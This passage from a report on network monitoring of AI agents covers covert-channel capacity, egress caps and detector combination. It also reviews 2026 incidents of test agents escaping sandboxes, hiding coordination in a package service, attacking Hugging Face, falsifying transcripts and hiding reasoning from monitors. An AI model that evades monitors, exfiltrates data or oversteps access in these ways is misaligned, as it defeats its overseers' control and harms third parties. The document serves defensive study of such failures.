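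The wording of a request is harder to predict. *Speculative Actions* (2025) had models guess an agent's next request to an outside service, and with three guesses they matched it exactly at most 46% of the time. Results varied greatly between models, largely because of phrasing. For example, two models might both search for physics Nobel laureates of the 1970s but put the words in a different order. The monitor has to count that difference because the order could carry a message, even though it hardly matters to the person who wants the list.

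A monitor can measure this freedom by applying the surprise score used earlier for destinations to each token, with probabilities from a language model. The scores add up to roughly the size of the text after compression with that model. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed chatbot conversations this way in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. A general-purpose model reduced them to 18% of their original size, and versions adapted to particular topics reduced them to 9%, or about 1.5 bits per token. At that rate, a message of a little over 200 tokens could carry a 40-character password even when the monitor predicts the text well. Tool calls may be more predictable than conversation, but an agent that writes emails or bug reports sends a lot of free text.

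A model's provider can predict its output much more precisely by running the model again. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which a trusted server takes a random sample of replies and repeats the computation with the same model, prompt and random seed. Small rounding differences between runs left only about 2% of tokens undetermined. For one 30-billion-parameter model, the researchers calculated that an attacker who controlled the original server could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity for hidden data without being detected. If the server sent a terabyte of replies a day, stealing a 1-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of one.

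This check catches an attacker who tampers with the model's output, but not a model that chooses to leak. If an injection causes the model to hide a password in its reply, the second run includes the same injection in its input and produces the same reply, so the check passes. The scheme explicitly excludes leaks that the model intends, which matter most for a hijacked or scheming agent.

The same problem affects any predictor with access to everything the agent sees. If that includes a password, the predictor may correctly predict a request containing it, and the monitor would count almost no outbound information. In Borders and Prakash's method, the predictor uses only information that is public or has already crossed the network, so a secret from the user's machine always counts. A monitor for agents would also need to withhold private material from its predictor.

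Borders describes an older system, TightLip, that ran a second copy of a program without access to sensitive data and treated any difference in output as a possible leak. With agents, the two copies would often word their requests differently even when neither was leaking data. A legitimate request may also depend on private data, as when an invoice agent looks up a vendor named in a confidential document.

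### Caps on outbound volume

With a cap on outbound data, defenders don't need to predict how someone will try to steal it. Rinberg and colleagues point out that if only 10 gigabytes can leave a data centre, nobody can steal more than that through its network connection. A cap is most useful for protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because they are far larger than most of the messages it needs to send.

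One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so at 10 megabits a second it takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days, to send. A 40-character password at 8 bits per character is only 320 bits. The table compares them with a 10-megabyte customer database at three speeds:

| Cap | 1 TB of weights | 10 MB database | 40-character password |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 8 seconds | 0.00003 seconds |
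| 10 kilobits a second | 25 years | 2.2 hours | 0.03 seconds |
| 1 bit a second | 250,000 years | 2.5 years | 5.3 minutes |

Nine days may be long enough for a security team to notice the theft and stop it. But to give the team even an hour to stop the theft of the password, the cap would have to be below a tenth of a bit per second, which is too slow for almost any useful agent. The agent in the earlier example uploads an average of 2 megabytes per task, enough to hold 50,000 such passwords.

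In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold its models' weights. Its security systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The company expected eventually to set the limits so low that even an attacker who had seriously compromised its other systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. To introduce the controls, the company also had to work out how data was leaving its systems, which helped with detection more generally. The announcement gives no figures for the limits.

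Anthropic does not appear to have published a detailed update on these controls since. In October 2026 it reported building a prototype of its main workflows and infrastructure under "extreme security practices", as part of a wider research project.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written for organisations that need to protect model weights, recommends enforcing the cap in hardware so that it holds even if an attacker evades every detector. The standard assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and it calls for other controls when this isn't true. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that attackers may be able to compress the weights before sending them, so a defender should use the compressed size to calculate how long sending them would take.

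The cap also has to apply to the combined outbound traffic of all the servers. If each of 10,000 servers had its own limit of 10 megabits a second, together they could send a terabyte in 80 seconds.

A cap is harder to impose when legitimate traffic is heavy. A data centre capped at 10 megabits a second can send 108 gigabytes a day, but according to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, providers often send and receive hundreds of gigabytes. Better compression would allow a lower cap. In the 2026 tests, the adapted models compressed text to about an eighth of gzip's output size, although the recipient would need the same models to decompress it. The SL5 standard suggests moving data-heavy work inside the protected area so that only the results have to leave.

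A defender could also cap the unpredictable bits instead of all the bytes. Metere's monitor gives each destination a budget of bits that refills at a fixed rate. It estimates how much hidden data a message could carry, subtracts that from the budget, and delays or cancels suspicious messages once the budget runs out. Metere tested the system against 15 ways of hiding data and reports that it eliminated all but one and limited the other. These were Metere's own examples, so the result is weaker evidence about methods Metere did not anticipate.

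Even a budget in bits can't allow many requests and also protect passwords. Suppose every request counts for 14 bits, as in the browsing example. With a budget of 100 bits a day, an agent would need more than three days to send out a 320-bit password, but it could make only seven requests a day. An agent that makes 500 requests a day needs a daily budget of 7,000 bits, which is enough to send out 21 such passwords.

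### Templates, caches and fewer services

A request template gives the agent a fixed form to fill in. An invoice agent might choose one of 500 vendors and mark the invoice as approved or rejected, while ordinary software writes the rest of the request. The two choices carry at most about 10 bits per request, so an attacker would need at least 32 requests to send the password this way. A template also makes misuse easier to notice, since a run of payments to unrelated vendors would look odd to an accountant. But the agent can no longer explain an unusual invoice or ask the vendor a question.

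The agent may still choose when to submit the form, so timing needs a separate control. Metere notes that random delays reduce the information the agent can send through timing, while releasing messages on a fixed schedule removes it. Both measures slow the agent down.

Rinberg and colleagues tested a template close to the narrowest possible. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted a problem and then asked the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 ten questions. Opus could answer only yes or no, so it sent ten bits in all. Among problems that Haiku had failed and a stronger model could solve, the exchange corrected 23–72% of Haiku's answers on easier benchmarks and 7–38% on harder ones. The 72% came from only 12 problems, and no other benchmark exceeded 40%.

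Opus's answers may have contributed little to Haiku's improvement. Haiku corrected 23% of its mistakes on a set of school mathematics problems when Opus answered its questions, and 19% when Haiku answered them itself. On competition mathematics, Haiku did slightly better without Opus. A template this narrow would therefore lose most of the stronger model's advantage. The tests used problems with checkable answers, and an agent asked to write a report would probably lose more of that advantage.

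An organisation can reduce the number of requests that leave its network by caching journals, software packages or reference sites and letting its agents search the local copies. An agent's choice of page then reveals nothing to an outsider, provided the organisation updates the copies on a fixed schedule instead of whenever an agent requests something. Borders proposed a milder version for browsers, in which a proxy fetches everything a page needs as soon as someone opens it.

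A cache suits a coding agent that uses the same few hundred packages, but not a research agent that needs a paper published this morning. There seems to be little published evidence on how much worse current agents perform when they work from caches.

Letting agents reach fewer services limits who can receive a hidden message. Borders and Prakash warned in 2008 that an attacker could post stolen data on any site that displays what its visitors submit, including useful ones such as Wikipedia. The attack on Superhuman's email assistant used a Google form in a similar way. An organisation could block such services or let agents read them without posting, but a coding agent that can't post to a public code host can't report a bug or submit a fix there. Even with uploads blocked, an agent could encode a message in its choice of pages, which anyone with access to the site's logs could observe.

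## What network monitoring caught and missed in real incidents

In 2025 and 2026, several organisations published accounts of agents that had reached systems they should not have. Unlike benchmark results, these accounts include what people did with the evidence. Monitoring can fail in three ways. It may produce no signal, because nothing recorded the traffic or because the traffic looked like permitted work. Staff may not examine a log or alert in time, or they may examine it and misjudge it. A better detector would help with the first failure, but it would do little if staff receive a correct alert and let the agent continue.

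### OpenAI's early warnings

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for ways to cheat on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks a model to exploit a weakness in a piece of software.

The agents had no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran inside its research environment. Some other research workloads could also read web pages through a cache.

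The first warnings came in May, during training runs. Agents that lacked a file they needed began leaving notes for one another in the package service, and by May 26 they were using the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the service as a message board and saw instances of disallowed internet access. OpenAI's report doesn't mention any shutdown as a result. On May 26 the web cache also logged agents writing to Hugging Face with access tokens that other people had accidentally made public. The cache was meant for reading pages, so a rule on request methods could have flagged these uploads. OpenAI has no evidence that the uploads were connected to the July attack.

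On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep inside the research environment, a pattern that signature rules have long detected. Agents had gained administrator access to the package service the day before. Responders correctly traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the service as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop.

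The report does not give their reasons. A port sweep is unsurprising during a hacking test, so they may have taken the alert for one of the benign triggers that take up so much of a security team's time. The report also does not give the number of harmless alerts the staff handled in the same weeks, so it is hard to judge how reasonable the decision was. But the responders had also found agents communicating through a service meant to deliver software, which the test did not require.

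Late on July 4, the agents used the package service so heavily that it became unavailable. Monitoring raised an alert the next day, and responders found an unauthorised account and other changes that pointed to an administrator-level break-in. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness the agents had used and brought up a clean copy on July 6. The outage was a crude signal of high traffic volume, but it led to far more action than the accurate port-sweep alert had.

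Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had identified it on June 27. The repairs therefore addressed a vulnerable service but not the agents that kept looking for ways to misuse it.

### Traffic through a permitted service

The rebuilt service returned errors for three early attempts to reach outside addresses. Then, at six minutes past midnight UTC on July 8, an agent got through to a public bug-tracking page. On July 9 another agent tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls denied the request, and the agent went out through the package service instead. The made-up records below show how differently the two routes might appear in a log:

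```
Container gateway   container 41 > public website       denied
Container gateway   container 41 > package service      allowed
Service gateway     package service > public website    allowed
```

The denied request is a clear warning. The second record looks like the start of a software installation. The third includes the outside destination but not the container responsible, so an analyst would also need the package service's log to connect the container to the destination.

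OpenAI's timeline times many of the agents' requests to the minute, so records of them evidently survived. Yet its report mentions no alert about outbound traffic between July 8 and July 19. A baseline of the package service's normal traffic might have helped, because a service that fetches software has little reason to contact a bug tracker. On July 12, agents used the service to download a private 731-megabyte file. A volume threshold might have flagged that download, although some legitimate software is just as large.

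The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the tests came at 12:03 UTC on July 19. It flagged unusual calls by roles associated with the package service to the systems that manage accounts and permissions. By then, the agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI therefore discovered the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier, through an alert about activity that played no part in it.

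The alert came eleven and a half days after the first outside connection on July 8, and nearly eight days after an agent first ran a command on a Hugging Face server. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI employees began to see signs of the escape around the time of the alert, over the weekend of July 18 and 19, after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion.

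Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents took control of a machine that ran the package service and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the monitoring, but a monitor is less independent of agents that can obtain its credentials.

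The two companies took another day to connect their investigations. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was affected. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face also reported that its own investigation had turned up the network name of OpenAI's package service, so its records contained a direct clue to the source of the attack.

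OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and it has since added monitoring and rules for escalating alerts.

### Hugging Face's scattered alerts

Hugging Face, as the target of the intrusion, also had to detect the same agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to separate real signals from daily noise in security telemetry. Correlating several of these signals revealed the intrusion.

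That happened late in the attack. An agent first ran a command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on Saturday, July 11. The last action the company recovered was at 14:14 on Monday, July 13, after its security team had cut off network access. The agents were therefore able to run commands for about 46 hours.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a technology company's summary of Hugging Face's later report, says that several layers of the defences had produced signals. They included the monitoring of running programs and the system that collects security logs in one place. But nothing raised the severity of the alerts as it should have, and nobody combined them into a single picture while the attack was under way. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The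 change suggests that weekend cover contributed to the delay, though the company does not say so.

The agents also produced a lot of noise. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the company's summary, which covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 groups. Most of the actions failed, according to Forlini. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that the failures hid the successful path, and that staff had to correlate thousands of weak signals from several systems. When one approach failed, the agents tried others, so failures accumulated faster than people could read them.

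However, Hugging Face's monitors could not have seen all 17,600 actions. The company reconstructed them from logs that it retrieved, while stopping the intrusion, from an outside machine the agents had taken over and used as a base. It then matched those logs with records from its own platform. By noze's daily counts, about 4,900 of the actions took place on July 9 and 10, before the agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers, which leaves at most about 12,700 for the next three days. The total therefore measures how active the agents were, and Hugging Face must have received fewer warnings than that.

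Rules based on known bad destinations would have been little use, because the agents sent commands and results through ordinary public services with no bad reputation, including public datasets on Hugging Face itself. The agents also encoded much of what they took. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter as many stolen secrets as investigators recovered once they could decode the data. A proxy that looked for recognisable passwords in outbound requests might have missed a similar share. A baseline of normal traffic for the servers that processed datasets might have revealed a more promising clue, which was that they had begun to exchange frequent messages with unrelated public services.

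Network flow logs later ruled out bulk extraction from an internal Hugging Face database that agents had read. This required no decryption, because copying the whole database would have shown up as a large number of bytes transferred.

Hugging Face also used language models for the reconstruction, which took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its network.

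### The package cache and the agents' transcripts

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, describes an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI agents that they found unreliable. They conclude that about 1,200 agents used the main message board in July and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and its handling of the incident, so they did not assess why the alerts failed.

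The researchers did find evidence of how visible the misuse was. The agents left their messages as entries in one part of the package service's cache. OpenAI had wiped the cache on July 6, but by July 20 that part held about 20 million entries, of which about 1.2 million belonged to the message board. The researchers sampled the other 18.8 million and judged that fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use. That would be fewer than a million entries, so the agents had made this part of the cache grow at least 20 times as fast as it otherwise would have.

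A count of new entries per hour could have exposed growth on that scale without anyone reading a message. But OpenAI would have needed a baseline from a period when agents were using the service properly. Agents first wrote a file of their own to the service on April 20 and had a working message board by the middle of May, so a baseline from June would have treated some of the misuse as normal.

The agents believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they developed ways to falsify them. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, the recorded command differed from the one that ran. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, though it cannot rule out subtler ones. The agents wanted to fool the scorer, and METR saw no sign in their reasoning that they were trying to deceive people.

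This is some of the best evidence for recording traffic outside an agent's control. If a hidden command had contacted an outside server, a separate gateway would have logged the connection regardless of what the transcript contained.

The agents may also have been able to alter the network evidence. By July 19, they had administrator access to the cluster that ran the package service, and OpenAI copied the cache a day later. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had altered the entries in any important way, but cannot rule it out. The evidence would have been more reliable if the service had continuously copied its logs to a machine that the agents couldn't reach.

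Matching the records was also difficult. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no time for each action, so the researchers estimated the action times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. An analyst needs the time of each action from the start to match a connection to the tool call behind it.

Detection may be only part of the reason the attack ended. According to METR's timeline, at about 01:30 UTC on July 12 a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators, and METR does not know why. Activity had already fallen considerably by the time Hugging Face locked out the rest.

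### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice machine to find a hidden piece of text. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

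In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

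These incidents should have been much easier to detect than OpenAI's. The agents had a direct connection, so they didn't have to disguise their traffic as package downloads. An environment meant to have no internet access should never contact a public address, so a single such connection would have revealed the mistake, even to a defender with no baseline and no knowledge of attacks. A scan of 9,000 targets would also have set off many ordinary signature rules.

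Neither company noticed the three incidents when they happened. The earliest dates from April, and Anthropic found all three on July 23 and 24 by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It acknowledges that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, which implies that some relevant records existed. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions either. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package about an hour after it appeared, but Anthropic discovered that incident only through its own review weeks or months later.

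Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives part of the explanation. The company had relied largely on the environments being configured correctly, and for most evaluations it checked only a sample of transcripts after the runs finished. A security programme that began in April had set Anthropic's own computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, but it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other companies.

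The first review also missed a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January 2026. Anthropic discovered it about seven months later, in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. The break-in was in one of a set of transcripts that Anthropic's search had overlooked.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. In the second stage, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found no serious incidents beyond the same four. Those four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 1.3 million of the flagged transcripts. The base rate of serious misbehaviour can therefore be very low, even in a collection that includes many hacking tests. The first stage was still valuable because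 it removed 98% of the transcripts from review.

Connection logs would probably have been a much better first filter than transcripts. A transcript may contain web addresses that the agent never visited, because they appeared in a document or a piece of code. A gateway's log lists only the connections that machines tried to make. For an environment that should have been offline, it should have shown no successful connections to public addresses.

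The Mythos 5 incident also exposed a weakness in monitors that read a model's reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on its incidents, and they missed this one because the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this too. A record of a successful upload to the real PyPI would not have depended on what the model believed or wrote.

Anthropic's October 9 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes less serious cases found later, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

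In one of those cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police had marked the tip as spam and that they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A web form submission is a single small upload and would not stand out in flow records. A defender with a decrypting proxy could have flagged any form submitted to a site the agent only needed to read, but only if somebody had decided in advance that the task required no submissions.

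### A test with internet access allowed

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July 2026. According to its report *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

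Anthropic notes that this test, unlike Irregular's exercises, deliberately gave the model internet access. An alarm on any contact with a public address would therefore have been useless for detecting misbehaviour. Even the destination might not have looked odd, since legitimate research might involve the same code-hosting site that received the malicious code.

A monitor would have had to judge what the agent was doing at the site. Creating several accounts and submitting code are unusual actions for an agent that only needs to read, and a decrypting proxy could record both. But the proxy could identify them as violations only if the testers had written down which actions and targets were allowed. Flow records alone would probably have provided no useful signal.

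### Firewall alerts during Alibaba's training run

In an earlier case at Alibaba, network alerts led researchers directly to an agent's behaviour. *Let It Flow*, a December 2025 technical report by the company's researchers, describes ROME, a model trained to work as an agent by attempting tasks with tools and receiving rewards. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining and attempts to reach internal machines.

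The team first treated this as a conventional security problem, such as a misconfigured network rule or an outside intruder. But the violations kept recurring at irregular times across several runs. The researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. Without being prompted to do either, the agent had opened a tunnel to an outside address and used the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency.

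The researchers were initially wrong about the cause, but they kept investigating and corrected themselves using the firewall and training records. The firewall did not depend on the agent's own account, and the training records had usable timestamps, so the researchers could match connections to particular episodes. At OpenAI on June 27, responders identified the source correctly but then let the run continue.

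ROME's traffic was also relatively easy to detect, because mining software communicates in a recognisable way and a training server has no obvious reason to run it. By contrast, the agents at OpenAI sent their requests through a service they were allowed to use. Alibaba's experience is therefore good evidence that a firewall can expose an agent that makes no effort to blend in, but weak evidence about one that uses permitted routes.

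### How representative the incidents are

People at OpenAI saw evidence of trouble in May, on June 27 and on July 5, all before the attack on Hugging Face. More sensitive detectors might have added alerts, but the company's main failure up to that point was misjudging what it had already found. Anthropic's failure, by contrast, was not looking sooner, since its review uncovered the incidents quickly once somebody looked. An automatic check that offline environments really were offline might have prevented most of the delay.

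The published cases can't show how often monitoring misses misbehaviour altogether, because organisations can report only the incidents they discover. Cases that left no signal are likely to be missing from the record. Anthropic's fourth incident could easily have been missing too, since it came to light only because the company was preparing transcripts for somebody else.

Most of these agents were also taking hacking tests, which encourage scans, break-ins and persistent attempts to get around obstacles. That behaviour produces much more network traffic than gradually neglecting a goal or giving deliberately bad advice. A monitoring team that would have caught all the incidents below might still do poorly against misbehaviour that produces less traffic.

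| Incident | Evidence | Who saw it, and when | What followed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Disallowed internet access | An internal team, around May 26 | No shutdown reported | Signal misjudged or not passed on |
| OpenAI, June 27 | Port-sweep alert | On-call responders, who traced it to a test | The run continued | Signal misjudged |
| OpenAI, July 4–5 | Outage of the package service, then an alert | Incident responders, July 5 | Service rebuilt; tests resumed July 7 | Signal partly misjudged |
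| OpenAI, July 8–13 | Outside requests through the package service | Investigators, after July 19 | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Signal nobody examined in time |
| OpenAI, July 19 | Alert on unusual account and permission requests | Incident responders, the same day | Tests stopped; link to Hugging Face found July 20 | Caught, but after the attack |
| Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Alerts from several security systems | Security team, after model-assisted triage | Access cut off July 13 | Signals nobody combined in time |
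| Anthropic, January–July | Public connections from tests that should have been offline | Reviewers, in July and August | Tests paused; victims notified | Signal nobody examined |
| Anthropic, false police tip, July | A form submitted to a public website | Reported October 9 | Live internet access suspended for internal evaluations | Weak signal, found late |
| UK AI Security Institute, July | Actions on websites the test allowed | The institute, which reported them August 4 | Institute investigated the model's behaviour | Probably no signal in flow records |
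| Alibaba, ROME training, 2025 | Firewall alerts | The training team, over several runs | Alerts matched to the agent's tool calls | Cause misjudged at first, then caught |

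## Combining traffic with other evidence and acting on an alert

Organisations that run agents usually have records besides network traffic, which may include the reasoning a model writes before it acts, the transcript of its tool calls, and reports from sensors on the machine where its tools run. These records cover different stages of an action, so they can reveal misbehaviour at different times.

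### Reasoning, transcripts and host sensors

An agent's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's agents needed a missing file and considered leaving a note about it for other agents. It then wrote the note to the package service that agents later used as a message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes this reasoning, which a monitor could have flagged before the agent sent the note.

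An agent's reasoning can also explain otherwise ambiguous traffic. During the July attack, an agent wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." Flow records from the same moment might have shown only a request to a public website. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

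Host sensors can reveal preparations that produce no network traffic. On July 9, an agent at OpenAI gained full control of the virtual machine that ran its test environment, and only then tried to reach the internet. A sensor on that machine might have reported the break-in before the gateway denied the agent's request. But an agent with full control of a machine may be able to switch off the sensor.

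| Record | Earliest evidence | What it misses | Whether the agent can shape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | The plan | Unstated plans, false beliefs, compromised tools | Yes, the model writes it |
| Tool-call transcript | The requested action | Anything a tool does beyond the request | Sometimes, if the agent can alter the log or what a command runs |
| Host sensor | A process, file change or connection on the machine | Work on other machines | Yes, if the agent controls the machine |
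| Network record | The connection | Local actions and, without decryption, content | It chooses the requests but cannot edit a log it cannot reach |

OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company had already studied the incident closely when it made this claim, and says it used what it learned to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour. It gives no false positive rate. The claim is therefore good evidence that the agents' reasoning revealed what they were doing, but weaker evidence that the monitor would catch a different kind of attack.

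Network records might have given an even earlier warning. Agents first used the package service to reach outside websites on May 26, more than six weeks before one of them ran a command on a Hugging Face server. After OpenAI rebuilt the service, agents reached outside websites through it again on July 8, more than three days before that command. A rule against such requests could have raised an alarm on either date, though such a rule is easier to think of after the incident.

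How early a warning comes also depends on when the monitor runs. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews interactions within 30 minutes after they end, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. An agent might therefore write down a harmful plan and carry it out before the monitor reads it.

### How training can hide reasoning

A reasoning monitor depends on the model continuing to write down what it intends. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent during the run, but features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more frequent. The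 share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. But OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had already reported a similar effect: penalising "bad thoughts" led models to hide their intent without stopping most of the misbehaviour.

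Developers can train on models' reasoning without noticing. Anthropic found that it had accidentally done this in a fraction of its training runs, and traced the problem to several misconfigurations. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, which nobody knew when it was released because the relevant benchmark did not exist yet.

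These findings favour keeping a record that the model does not write. An agent that stops mentioning its plan to upload a file still has to send the file over the network. However, many of the shortcuts that models learn in training, such as writing code that passes a test without solving the problem, require no unusual connection. Google's result shows a weakness in reasoning monitors, but it does not show that traffic monitors would catch what reasoning monitors miss.

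Training could also make network records less useful. If developers penalised a model whenever it set off a traffic monitor, the model might learn to misbehave in ways that do not set it off. When Anthropic added a classifier to its training environments to detect escape attempts, it modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

### Matching tool calls to connections

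A defender can compare the transcript with the network record to find actions that appear in only one of them. For each tool, the defender lists the connections it should cause, with their destinations, approximate sizes and how soon they should start. Software then matches each logged call to the connections from the same task and flags any connection without a matching call.

Suppose an agent fetches a paper, runs some tests on its own machine and posts a short message. The made-up records below omit the model calls the harness makes after each step, which the defender can match separately.

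```
Tool calls
14:02:10  web_fetch      papers.example.org/2026/drift.pdf
14:02:40  run_tests      local files only
14:03:05  send_message   chat.example, 1 kB

Connections
14:02:11  papers.example.org   3 kB out     2.1 MB in   matches web_fetch
14:02:43  files.example.net    1.8 MB out   1 kB in     no matching call
14:03:06  chat.example         2 kB out     1 kB in     matches send_message
```

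The upload to files.example.net began three seconds after the tests started, but tests that use only local files should not make network connections. An analyst could use a host sensor to identify which process opened the connection. The upload might come from a test library sending a crash report to its developers, or from malicious code in a package that the tests loaded.

This check can detect compromised tools, which may leave no trace in the transcript, and agents that falsify the transcript. METR found false commands in about 7% of transcripts, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both can be true if the logs correctly recorded what the agent requested but the machine ran something else, or if METR and OpenAI meant different logs.

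The check does not help when a hijacked agent openly requests the harmful action. If the agent calls an upload tool and the upload follows, the two records match. The defender then has to compare the call with the user's task. A tool can also hide extra data inside an expected connection, although a large discrepancy in size might reveal it.

Many unmatched connections will be harmless, such as those from redirected downloads, software updates or a single shell command, which can open many. An organisation would need to run the check on ordinary tasks for a while to learn which connections each tool normally makes.

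The same method could apply to shared services. Each outside request from a package service should match a package that an agent asked to install. The July 8 request to a public bug tracker would probably have failed that test, even though the agent's own connection to the package service looked normal.

### Combining independent signals

Two weak signals can together provide strong evidence if they are wrong for different reasons. Their combined strength is easiest to calculate with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. If one task in 1,000 involves misbehaviour, the odds before any alarm are 1 to 999.

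The likelihood ratio (LR) of an alarm is the detector's recall divided by its false positive rate. It measures how much more often the alarm occurs in misbehaving tasks than in benign ones. If two alarms are independent among misbehaving tasks and also among benign tasks, Bayes' rule gives

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂

Deep Fingerprinting's recall of 0.85 and false positive rate of 0.011 give a likelihood ratio of about 77. If the prior odds are 1/999, one alarm raises them to about 0.077, a probability of about 7%. A second, independent alarm with the same error rates raises the odds to about 6, a probability of about 86%.

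The table shows what this would mean for 100,000 tasks a day, 100 of which involve misbehaviour. The last row assumes that, of the tasks the first detector flags, the second also flags 30% of the benign ones and 90% of the misbehaving ones.

| When to raise an alert | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector raises an alarm | 85 | 1,099 | 7% |
| Either of two independent detectors does | 98 | 2,186 | 4% |
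| Both independent detectors do | 72 | 12 | 86% |
| Both correlated detectors do | 77 | 330 | 19% |

Requiring both alarms removes nearly all the false alerts but misses 13 more misbehaving tasks than one detector alone. The benefit is much smaller when the detectors are correlated, because the second likelihood ratio must be calculated among tasks the first detector has already flagged. In this example that ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, instead of 77.

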